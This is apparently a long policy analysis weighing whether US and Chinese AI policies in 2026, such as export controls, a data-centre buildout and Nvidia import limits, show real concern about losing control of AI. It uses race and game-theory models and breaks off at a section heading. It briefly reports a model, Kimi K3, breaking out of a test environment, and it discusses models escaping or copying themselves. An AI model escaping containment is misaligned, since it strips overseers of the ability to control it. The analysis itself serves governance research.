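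The draft controls treat open release more leniently than a private transfer, which is backwards if the aim is to prevent loss of control. If Moonshot wanted to give a new model to one bank in Singapore, it would need an ordinary licence, even though it would know who had the weights and could require the bank to monitor the model and delete it on request. It would get a licence automatically if it published the same weights to everyone with no such conditions. A government mainly concerned with keeping models under supervision would be stricter about publication. A government that wanted to keep Chinese technology out of particular foreign hands would have some reason to check the transfer to the bank, but even that aim is hard to reconcile with letting everyone have the same weights.

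### Registration, and the wait for a final rule

Part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before they export any of the 40 listed technologies, and this includes exports already under way. A company must register if it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, lets foreigners use it, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other cases. According to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), companies must state on the form who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and the export's value.

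Registration gives officials information but is not a licensing decision. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required companies to register while the rules were still in draft. The form also covers exports without a contract, which could mean open releases, since a company that posts weights online signs no contract with the people who download them. Akin wrote on 20 November that it was still unsettled which activities companies must register.

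The public had until 15 November to comment. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 17 November, as did the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) on 3 December. For now, companies must register these exports, but the new bans and licence requirements do not apply until the ministries publish a final catalogue.

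### What companies did that autumn

Chinese developers became more cautious before there was a final rule. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October.

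The draft explains some of these decisions better than others. It would ban or restrict exports of models with strong hacking abilities, so a developer that wants foreign users has good reason to weaken those abilities. But the draft also offers an automatic licence for open release, which should have made it easy for Alibaba to release its flagship openly. Alibaba may have doubted that the licence would be automatic. It may also have wanted to sell more of its cloud services, which is probably why it kept an earlier Qwen model closed.

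The timing also suggests that the draft was not the only influence on Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing the weights in August, two months before the draft appeared. Moonshot had probably also done much of the work on K3.1 Pro by mid-October. The summer meetings could have influenced both companies, but so could security incidents. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, and in October the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

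The changes to Tencent's and Moonshot's models could slightly lower the risk of losing control by making escape harder, but they don't reduce a model's tendency to attempt it. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing hacking material from the training data was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no current method eliminates the risk.

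### What MOFCOM meant by control

MOFCOM said that its management of these technologies would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The ministry has legal authority over exports, so the phrase has more practical weight here than in a diplomatic statement. In the text reproduced by IT之家, the promise immediately follows a warning that AI for writing malicious code could harm national security and humanity if "non-state actors" or malicious organisations obtained it. "Human control" therefore appears to refer mainly to keeping dangerous tools away from people who would misuse them.

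The ministry also used *shikong*, the Chinese word for loss of control, twice. It first wrote of preventing technology from getting out of control and spreading improperly. That answer covered all 40 technologies, including solar panels, so the word can't have meant machines that resist their operators. The second time, the ministry called for talks with other countries about the risks of AI spreading and getting out of control. That could include runaway systems, but the ministry did not say what it meant.

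#### Protecting technology

The choice of technologies fits best with a wish to protect Chinese industry. The list includes solar cells, which pose no risk of loss of control, and its AI entries include chip designs and methods for running large clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* cites Chinese analysts who said the revision was needed to stop core technologies flowing out of the country. A commentary in the same outlet, *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, objects to American investment rules, which it says led some funds to make Chinese start-ups leave China.

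MOFCOM added that it would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. A model that fell out of the top ten could therefore become free to export without becoming any safer. Officials could argue that exporting an outdated model poses little extra risk because it adds little to what foreigners already have, but a government that only wanted to protect a commercial lead would adopt the same rule.

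#### Bargaining with Washington

Beijing has used the catalogue in a dispute with Trump before. In August 2020 Trump was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. MOFCOM then added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue, and a Chinese trade expert said ByteDance should consider halting negotiations over the sale, according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020). The October 2026 draft came between Xi's two autumn meetings with Trump. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, welcomed it as giving China its own leverage against American hardware controls.

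MOFCOM denied that it was targeting any country. It could still gain leverage without blocking any models. In 2025 Chinese officials severely disrupted the world's supply of rare earths by processing ordinary export licences slowly, and Colville notes that they could one day delay AI releases similarly. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, also concludes that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of models, but is not doing so now.

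#### Preventing misuse

The ban on exporting hacking tools is the part of the draft that fits best with a concern about safety. It covers AI that could help criminals attack Chinese systems from abroad, and it has no automatic exception for open release. A government worried only about profit would have had less reason to include it. But preventing misuse is hard to separate from protecting the state here, because the draft names infrastructure, defence and government systems.

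### A rule that stops at the border

The catalogue would not limit what anyone does with AI inside China. A Chinese company could train a model above every threshold and connect it to a power grid without an export licence. The draft would ban exports of advanced agents designed for critical infrastructure, but it would not stop Chinese operators from using them at home. If a model in Hangzhou copied itself to other computers and its developer could not stop it, the danger would be the same whether or not the developer had permission to export it.

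An export rule can still reduce the risk by favouring online access, which lets the developer supervise the model and shut it down. The draft does this by exempting services and requiring licences for weights, but it loses most of the benefit by granting an automatic licence for open release.

China could regulate domestic use through other rules, so leaving it out of an export catalogue doesn't prove neglect. In early November the state planning agency said it was speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, and an official said China intended to build security into the development process. Such standards could address loss of control much more directly than export controls if they required developers to test whether a model can be stopped.

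### How much restraint the draft shows

MOFCOM gave human control as one of its reasons for the draft, which American officials did not do for their chip rules or for suspending foreign access to Anthropic's models. The draft would probably lower the risk of losing control of AI slightly, because it would ban exports of models that are good at hacking, escaping and copying themselves. But a government that was not worried about losing control could easily have written most of it to protect its best technology, gain leverage over Washington and keep hacking tools from its enemies.

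The burden has also been small so far. Companies have to fill in forms and live with uncertainty, and some may lose partnerships with foreign cloud providers. The state gives up little, because Chinese companies can still sell AI services abroad and can expect to keep publishing weights. The draft also commits the government to little, because MOFCOM can change it before it takes effect or revise the catalogue later, as it has done several times.

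If an observer thinks a government afraid of losing control would propose a draft like this with probability 0.6, and an unconcerned one with probability 0.45, the proposal would raise the observer's belief in Beijing's sincerity from 50% to about 57%. A MOFCOM requirement for a safety review before every open release of a leading model would have been stronger evidence, because it would have risked the foreign popularity of Chinese AI, which an unconcerned government would rarely do. If the probabilities for that requirement were 0.3 and 0.05, the same observer's belief would rise from 50% to about 86%.

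The final catalogue could move the draft closer to that second case. If officials used the licence for open releases to test models and sometimes refuse publication, the controls would be a real check on releasing weights, which Beijing cannot undo. If they approved every application without review, the controls would only give them a record of which weights left China and when.

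## China's computing buildout and its limits on Nvidia imports

In early November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports into mainland China. Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, and the government was planning a national network of data centres. The terms on which Beijing admitted a few H200s fit much better with protecting Chinese chipmakers than with caution about AI, although keeping good chips out does slow AI development.

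### The national network

China's state planning agency was drafting a plan in June 2026 to spend about two trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on data centres, according to Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. Two state companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, would run most of the sites and link them into one network by 2028. The plan was at an early stage and could change.

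It is part of a larger programme called the Six Networks, which covers water, electricity, telecommunications, computing, logistics and underground pipes. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) cites an estimate by China Securities that the whole programme will cost more than 26 trillion yuan by 2030.

Accounts differ on who will pay for the computing. Bloomberg's sources said the money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. The Straits Times reports that computing, like power and communications, should rely primarily on corporate investment. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already announced the same figure in January 2025, as a projection of the total investment that new data infrastructure guidelines would bring about. If the two trillion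 yuan comes from that projection, part of it is a forecast of spending by others. However, Bloomberg's sources said the two trillion yuan excludes private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose spending a projection of total investment would presumably include.

The network builds on an older programme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which places data centres in the west of the country. Eastern China has most of the demand for computing but high building costs, while the west has plenty of resources and few customers, according to People's Daily (2026). The programme now has eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres. In Inner Mongolia, renewable electricity costs about 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour and outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months a year, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

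Local governments compete for these projects. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that Jiujiang, a city outside western China, subsidizes computing, rewards electricity use and has an investment fund of two billion yuan, of which it has already spent a little over half.

Cheap power gives China a limited advantage because chips cost far more than electricity. At Inner Mongolia's price, a year of electricity for a 100-megawatt site running continuously would cost about $44 million. The 71,000 H200-class chips the site could hold would cost about $1.8 billion at $25,000 each, or 40 times as much. China can offer developers desert land and cheap power, but it has much more trouble supplying the chips.

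### The scale of the spending

Two trillion yuan over five years is 400 billion yuan a year, or about $59 billion. Four American companies planned to spend roughly $725 billion in 2026, about 12 times as much. Trivium calls the Chinese figure "peanuts" and expects China to need far more to spread AI through its economy.

The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a state plan against private companies' spending. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also build data centres. Data centres cost less in China, where labour, components and construction are cheaper and local governments offer incentives. Bloomberg's sources said integrating the electricity grid would raise the plan's total to at least five trillion yuan.

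The table converts the main figures to dollars at the rate Bloomberg used. The Tencent figures come from China Securities Journal (2026), and the chip orders come from *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| State data-centre plan, yearly average | $59 billion |
| The same plan with the power grid, yearly average | At least $147 billion |
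| Tencent, all capital spending in 2025 | $12 billion |
| Tencent, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| Orders by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 | More than $35 billion at list price |
| Four American companies, planned for 2026 | $725 billion |

These amounts overlap and cover different periods, so they can't be added together, but they show that private spending in China is large compared with the state's. Three companies ordered more than three million units of the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful product that complies with American export rules. Those orders are worth over half a year's spending under the state plan, but they may not all be delivered. Tencent's capital spending grew only 3% in 2025 and missed its target because, as its president Martin Lau told investors, the company had long been unable to buy the chips it wanted.

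Computing capacity is growing faster than one might expect from these budgets. China Daily reports that the country had 2,185 exaflops of computing for AI in June 2026, up 177% in a year. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, so the total matches the combined speed of about 2.2 million H200 chips. If one developer could use all of it as a single machine at 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32 hours.

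No developer can use all of China's computing power, because the chips belong to many owners and come from different manufacturers, and some have stood idle. In Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026), an executive at a computing centre in Zhengzhou recalls that customers were using less than half of the network's capacity before operators began moving work between sites. Reducing this waste is one of the main reasons for linking the data centres.

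### Wide use or one large training run

A data centre can affect the risk of losing control of AI in two ways. A developer that uses it for one enormous training run may produce a model with new, dangerous abilities. If thousands of companies use it to run existing models, the models gain no new abilities, but AI agents do more work in more places, and people may come to depend on them too much to switch them off.

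Chinese officials talk mostly about the second use. They want computing to be as easy to buy as electricity. The *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026), the March 2026 text of the national plan for 2026–2030, promises cheaper computing for small and medium-sized firms. Typical examples in the Chinese press include a hospital in Hubei that gets a first analysis of a CT scan in under ten seconds, and a small company in Beijing that produces weather forecasts.

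Demand for this kind of computing has exploded. China's daily use of tokens passed 140 trillion in March, more than 1,000 times the level two years earlier, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. If the average model used 20 billion parameters on each token:

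**140 trillion tokens × 2 × 20 billion = 5.6 × 10^24 operations a day**

At that rate, ordinary use in China would take 18 days to consume as much computing as a 10^26 FLOP training run. The average size is an assumption, and a larger one would raise the total in proportion. On these figures, ordinary use would take up less than a tenth of the country's AI computing capacity.

A government that builds computing capacity for wide use also gets machines that can train large models. In June, Chongqing's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) set a target of 100 exaflops and more than 10,000 companies using computing power by 2027. If the companies shared the computing power equally, each would have the equivalent of about ten H200s, enough to run a service or adapt an existing model. If the city gave all of it to one developer, and the chips could work together, the developer could finish a training run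 of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

A network of data centres in eight regions is a poor substitute for one big cluster because distance slows the exchange of data between chips. During ordinary training, all the chips have to combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, these adjustments take up two trillion bytes, at two bytes per parameter. Sending them between cities at 400 gigabits per second would take 40 seconds, so the exchanges alone would take 46 days in a run with 100,000 steps.

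The obstacle may not last, because researchers are developing methods, such as the one in the DES-LOC paper, that let distant machines exchange data less often. If two sites exchanged updates only once every hundred steps, the same run would lose about 11 hours. Fang Lei of Jiuzhang, which sells computing power, told China Securities Journal that developers of foundation models could already buy capacity from two suppliers in different places and use it together over the new high-speed lines.

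The draft five-year plan also leaves open the possibility of much larger training runs. It calls for a study of whether to build "ultra-large" AI clusters, and the next section calls for exploring paths to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Neither is a decision to attempt a record-breaking training run. At the end of March, the Chinese news site Huanqiu said the country could train dozens of models at once, each with hundreds of billions of parameters, which suggests many competing developers more than it suggests a single national project.

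Wide use of AI also risks creating dependence on it. The Six Networks programme includes an AI system that would monitor the electricity grid in real time, adjust the flow of power, and match renewable supply to the needs of data centres. Such a system could make the grid more reliable, but operators would need to keep the skills and equipment to run the grid without it. Otherwise, they could lose control of the grid even if the system never resisted them.

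### The H200s that Beijing kept out

Washington approved almost 880,000 AI chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but Beijing had doubts about them from the beginning. Within weeks of Trump's announcement, Chinese officials held emergency meetings on whether to admit the H200, which was about six times as powerful as the H20. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes a proposal to require companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200. Nvidia hoped to start shipping by mid-February and expected initial orders of 40,000 to 80,000 chips. In May it still had no revenue from H200 sales in China.

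Beijing eased its import limits slightly in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips if they explained how many they needed and why, according to a report by The Information that Bloomberg summarises in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be under 200,000, less than half of what companies had requested. Asianet Newsable's *China Could Reportedly Let BABA, ByteDance, DeepSeek Buy NVDA H200 Chips* gives further conditions from the same report. Companies could use the chips only for training, and only with public data, not sensitive customer information. They were to give priority to Chinese processors for running finished models.

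ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese officials were issuing import licences case by case, and that most of each company's US purchase allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many, though it was the obvious place for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, and Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments that month.

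#### What the limits cost

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong amount to about 600 exaflops, or 27% of the AI computing that China had in June. National capacity had grown by about 1,400 exaflops in the previous year, so the stockpile equaled only about five months of growth at that rate.

The loss was worse for the leading developers than this average implies. CNA reports that Chinese alternatives have yet to match the H200's capabilities, which are especially useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software. Companies paid heavily to get around the shortage. By the end of October, an unofficial seller in mainland China could ask more than six million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing was only partly responsible for the shortage, because American export controls had restricted supply for years.

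#### Why accept the cost

Beijing was reluctant, the Straits Times reports, because it feared that a flood of American processors would hold back China's own chip industry and because it saw a cybersecurity risk in foreign chips. The restriction to public data fits the concern about cybersecurity, and nearly everything else fits the concern about the chip industry. A company that can fill its data centres with H200s has little reason to adopt a weaker Chinese chip with unfamiliar software.

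The rule on training and inference makes sense as industrial policy. Chinese chips can already run many finished models, so officials reserved that large and growing market for them and admitted Nvidia's chips where domestic ones were not yet good enough. In Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, analysts say that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while staying focused on self-sufficiency.

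The rule makes little sense as a precaution against losing control of AI. Beijing reserved the H200s, the best chips it admitted, for training. Officials who feared what larger training runs might produce would have had reason to do the opposite and let companies use the chips only to run existing models. Beijing also let companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, where a training run would be no safer and Chinese officials would find it harder to supervise.

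The rule's cap of 200,000 chips limits training only loosely, because a single developer with all of them could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Officials also raised no reported objection to companies adding as many Chinese chips as they could find.

### Chips, memory and the conditions on state money

The Chinese government wants to make Nvidia's H200 unnecessary. In its draft five-year plan, it promises "extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in integrated circuits, from design to production, and lists high-performance AI chips among its research goals. State investment funds would help pay for the data-centre plan, which would give Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market. The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all* names Huawei and the memory manufacturer CXMT among the companies the effort depends on. Memory is essential because a large model's weights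 must be stored close to the processors that use them.

In 2025 the Chinese government told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in NDTV Profit's *China Readying $295-Billion Blueprint To Power National AI Grid*. The 2026 plan would require at least 80% of the technology in the national network to come from local suppliers. The two rules are compatible if the foreign share includes no AI chips, but officials may have relaxed the 2025 rule. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* notes that Chinese factories could struggle to make enough chips to meet the 2028 target.

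Some of the conditions concern security. In May a Chinese agency approved nine types of domestic AI chips, including products from Huawei and Alibaba, which made it possible to use them in more sensitive industries. The review covered the chips but not the models that customers would train on them. Guiyang Daily quotes Xi calling for "secure and controllable" digital infrastructure, but he was describing networks and data centres.

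None of the reported terms requires a developer to test its model for deception, report a large training run or show that it can shut a system down. The draft five-year plan calls for risk management throughout an AI system's life, with safety assessments, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which are close to the measures Xi asked for in Shanghai. But these appear in a separate chapter on regulation, and the section on computing does not make access to state-funded machines depend on them.

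Beijing could fairly easily require customers to test their models before using the data centres. Biden's lease terms for federal land had already tied the use of a site to testing. Beijing would have more leverage than he did, because state companies would operate most of the data centres and could refuse customers that had not done the testing.

The network could also help officials notice dangerous training runs. The draft plan calls for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power, and a national platform is connecting the systems of 31 provincial-level regions. The platform's stated purpose is to match customers with spare capacity, but its records could show that one customer was collecting a very large number of chips, if it covered private data centres and someone were assigned to check. Bloomberg reports that it is still unclear how the network would work with the private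 hubs, where the largest training runs may well take place.

### What an observer can learn from the two policies

Beijing's official reasons for the buildout are growth, industrial strength and competition with the United States, and its reasons for the import limits are self-sufficiency and cybersecurity. It has not presented either policy as a way to keep AI under human control, so neither can show whether it would keep a promise to do that.

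The buildout probably raises the risk of losing control of AI somewhat. How much depends on what operators do with the machines and how many of them private companies would have built anyway. By mid-2026, leading private computing companies had invested more than 200 billion yuan in Inner Mongolia alone. The state's own contribution is to lower the cost of power and connections and to create demand for domestic chips. A government with no fear of AI would do all this, and one that feared AI but wanted factories, hospitals and small firms to use it would probably do most of it. If an observer put the probability of the buildout at 0.95 for the first government and 0.85 for the second, a 50% belief that Beijing's stated fear is sincere would fall to about 47%.

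The missing safety condition deserves more weight than the building itself, since it would have been easy to add. But it is weaker evidence than Trump's removal of the testing term, because that requirement was already in place and Chinese officials may still be planning to regulate models through separate rules.

The import limits probably lowered the risk of losing control of AI slightly in the short run by delaying some training. But they aren't evidence that Beijing is more worried about that risk, because a government that wanted independence from American chips would have kept most of the H200s out anyway. A costly restriction can be good evidence of concern, but the cost of this one fell mainly on Alibaba, Tencent and their competitors. The exception for training is some evidence that Beijing is less worried.

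Both policies are easier to reverse than publishing weights. Beijing can admit the chips in Hong Kong by issuing more import licences, and it can order a state-run data centre to stop a training run. Self-sufficiency in chips would be harder to undo. If China achieved it, Washington could no longer slow Chinese training by withholding chips, so a slowdown would depend on a decision in Beijing.

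## What the cases share, and how far insincerity, rivalry and divided government explain them

The table puts the six policies to the five questions about actions and stated concerns.

| Policy | Official reason | Effect on the risk of losing control | Would an unconcerned government do it? | Who bore the cost | Can the government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip sales, then the November rule | Technological lead; stopping foreign rivals | Probably small, since few chips arrived | Yes, both | Sales: almost nobody. Rule: chip companies and their customers | Licences yes, delivered chips no |
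| US data centres | Dominance, prosperity, security | Probably some increase | Yes | The government gave up little | Partly; final permits are now hard to withdraw |
| US support for open weights; suspension of two closed models | Innovation; keeping models from foreign military intelligence | Uncertain | Yes, both | Suspension: Anthropic and its customers | Policies yes, published weights no |
| Chinese support for open weights | Innovation, independence, fairness to poorer countries | Probably a slight increase | Yes | Almost nobody in China | Policy yes, published weights no |
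| China's draft export controls | Preventing misuse; human control | Probably a slight decrease | Yes, most of it | Companies, mainly in paperwork | Yes |
| Chinese computing buildout and limits on Nvidia chips | Growth, self-sufficiency, cybersecurity | Buildout: some increase. Limits: a slight, temporary decrease | Yes, both | Limits: Alibaba, Tencent and their competitors | Mostly |

Even a government with no fear of losing control of AI would have had reasons to do nearly everything in the table, including imposing the restrictions. Neither government gave loss of control as its main reason for any of the restrictions. MOFCOM came closest in its October draft, but it emphasized misuse more than human control.

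All the restrictions also apply at a border. Washington limited which chips Chinese customers could buy or rent, and which people could use two of Anthropic's models. Beijing limited which chips could enter China and proposed limits on which weights could leave. Several of these measures hurt domestic companies, but none responded to the risk that a model might escape control by limiting what a company could train or run at home.

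China has at least one measure of that kind outside the six policies. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, recently told companies to control how their models behave, keep them traceable, test their safety and guard against loss of control. The measure's effect will depend on enforcement. In July, Xiaomeng Lu described China's requirements for general-purpose models as modest. The United States has no federal counterpart. No federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills to require this have stalled in Congress. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the federal approach as voluntary and "adoption-first".

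This pattern has at least three possible explanations. The governments may not mean what they say, they may mean it but be unwilling to stop alone, or the officials who are worried may not be the ones who make the decisions.

### Insincerity

If officials issue warnings mainly to win favour, the warnings should be strongest in front of audiences whose favour is valuable and should rarely lead to actions that require major sacrifices.

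Xi's speech in Shanghai partly fits this explanation. Lu suggests that Beijing gains credibility abroad by sounding concerned now that its models have nearly caught up, which would explain the speech's timing. She also notes in DigiChina's forum that more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state called in 2025 for binding "red lines" on AI. Showing them that China shares their worries could help Chinese companies in foreign markets.

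The setting of the speech supports her view. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces how the event grew out of domestic industrial policy in 2018 and became a platform for China's ambitions abroad. Xi attended in person for the first time in 2026, and in his speech he offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars.

However, Xi had already said similar things at home, to the Politburo in January and to the country's scientists in July. Foreigners can read the published summaries of such meetings, but only Chinese officials have to act on them.

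The timing is weak evidence of whether China is sincere. Lu is right that the tone sharpened as Chinese models improved, but a sincere government would also worry more as its models became more powerful. A Chinese expert committee also used the phrase "always under human control" in 2021, before China rose to the frontier.

Warning about loss of control also isn't an obvious way to appeal to the countries Xi was courting. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, writes that he was targeting the large part of the world without leading AI companies. Governments there are likely to care more about access to AI than about runaway systems, and Xi had open models and training places to offer them. The warning probably wasn't meant to sell Chinese models, though it may have been meant for a different audience, such as scientists and diplomats.

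MOFCOM also did not present the October draft as a major safety measure, though a government that mainly wanted credit for caution could have done so. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the revision was part of the ministry's routine management of technology trade.

A wish to please foreigners explains even less of what Trump has said, since he told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed global regulation. If he was trying to please anyone, it was probably American voters. He signed the White House Accord five weeks before the midterm elections, and the Accord let him show he was responding to that summer's break-ins without imposing a legal duty on any company.

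Scott Bessent's remark about "keeping human judgment firmly in command" is more likely to be diplomatic positioning. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he was speaking to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which exists to improve relations with China.

Insincerity best explains the cases where a government could have acted on safety without giving up much, but did not. Washington could have kept Biden's testing requirement, included open models in its voluntary tests and put safety conditions in chip licences. Beijing could have put similar conditions on the use of its state-funded data centres.

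It fits less well with quieter work on the problem, such as the research on AI control in Trump's Action Plan or the Chinese regulator's requirements. Neither government gets much praise for these. A government can also exaggerate a concern it really has. Beijing, for example, could be mildly worried about losing control of AI and find it useful to sound very worried.

### Rivalry

The two governments might be sincere and still race. Suppose each can either restrain its AI developers or let them accelerate. The illustrative numbers below show how bad each government expects the result to be, with the American number first in each cell.

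| | China restrains | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **The US restrains** | −5, −5 | −18, −2 |
| **The US accelerates** | −2, −18 | −15, −15 |

If China restrains its developers, the United States loses 5 by doing the same and only 2 by accelerating. If China accelerates, the United States loses 18 by restraining its developers and 15 by accelerating. Accelerating is better by 3 either way, and the same is true for China. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and lose 15 each, although each would lose only 5 if both restrained their developers.

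Neither government has to be lying in the example. Almost all of the 15 could be fear of losing control of AI. A government in this position would honestly warn about the danger while building data centres as fast as it could.

#### How much the example depends on its numbers

The −2 is the most doubtful figure. Getting ahead in ordinary weapons usually makes a country safer from its rival, but a country that gets ahead in AI is also the first to face whatever its own systems might do. If each side's leaders put the payoff from accelerating alone at −8, each side would prefer to restrain as long as the other did. They would then mainly need to reassure each other, because neither would gain by cheating.

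This result also depends on the −15. If both sides expected −20 from a full race instead, a government whose rival was already accelerating would do better to stop and accept −18. Rivalry therefore explains why worried governments accelerate, provided they are not so worried that they would rather lose the race. They must also believe that the winner could probably manage the technology. Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" fits that belief.

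#### Safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how much safety the competitors give up. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster.

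The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. The paper calls this "enmity". At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know each other's abilities, the result is simple:

**leader's safety level = leader's advantage in ability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1**

If the leader were any more careful, the other team would have reason to cut its own precautions and overtake it. If the leader's advantage is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 40%.

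The model gives some support both to people who want to preserve the American lead and to people who want better relations with China, since either change lets the leader be more careful. But it assumes that the leader would use the advantage for safety. In the model, the danger can also grow when teams know more about each other's abilities, which is awkward for diplomats. A team that learns it is only slightly behind knows that cutting a few corners could put it ahead. Washington and Beijing would therefore be wiser to exchange incident warnings and testing methods than details of how far their developers have got.

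A race can also become more dangerous as more teams join it. The United States and China each have several companies near the front, so an agreement between the two governments would end the race only if each could also restrain its own companies.

#### Which policies look like a race

Rivalry best fits the data centres in both countries and the American rule against renting large numbers of chips to Chinese companies. In each case a government either sped up its own side or slowed down the other.

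Rivalry is harder to reconcile with the American sale of H200s, because a country in a race doesn't normally sell equipment to its opponent. China's behaviour is odd for a rival too, since its companies publish models that Americans can download, and Beijing kept out about 600,000 chips that its developers wanted. Both countries' actions could still fit a longer race, in which American sales keep China dependent, open models win users, and import limits build a stronger chip industry. Officials may see it that way. But if selling chips and refusing to sell them can both be racing moves, calling it a race does little to help us predict which one a country will choose.

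Rivalry doesn't explain the missing safety conditions either. Testing models on federal land would hardly have slowed American developers, and it might have prevented an accident that would have slowed them much more.

#### Interest in mutual limits

Two governments trapped like those in the example above should both want a deal that moves them from −15 to −5. The 2026 dialogue is the main evidence that the United States and China want such a deal.

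*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes official American and Chinese texts that are encouragingly similar, matching almost word for word except that the American one uses "super intelligence". The presidents also agreed orally in November to keep humans involved in military decisions, a small mutual limit on how armies use AI.

Earlier talks had achieved little. American and Chinese officials first met formally on AI in Geneva in 2024, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest, apart from the later understanding on nuclear weapons. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, considered May 2026 a much better time for talks. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe raising loss of control with Chinese counterparts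 on a trip to China that spring. They concluded that there was a basis for structured talks, though they went as private researchers and could not make commitments on anyone's behalf.

But an exchange of views does not limit anyone's training runs. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to share concerns about loss of control and start discussing how to moderate the pace of development. Both governments rejected a slowdown that month.

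The example predicts that neither government will slow down alone. It does not explain why neither publicly offered to slow down if the other did. A government that made such an offer would lose little if the other side refused, and both could benefit greatly if it accepted. Officials may have doubted that they could check whether the other side was complying. This is a serious obstacle, because mutual restraint lasts only if each side can catch the other cheating. In the example, a country that cheats gains 3 at first but loses 10 in every later round once its rival responds, so quick detection removes most of the incentive to cheat.

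Governments that wanted mutual limits would therefore have good reason to build ways to check them, but so far they have done little. Lee and Hedlin point out that neither country's AI companies currently provide the information an incident channel would need. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, enough to buy about 600 H200 chips at $25,000 each. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million. China has no single specialised body with the same job.

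The dialogue is some evidence that rivalry prevents action on a real concern, but the lack of an offer is evidence that the concern is not very strong.

### The nuclear precedent

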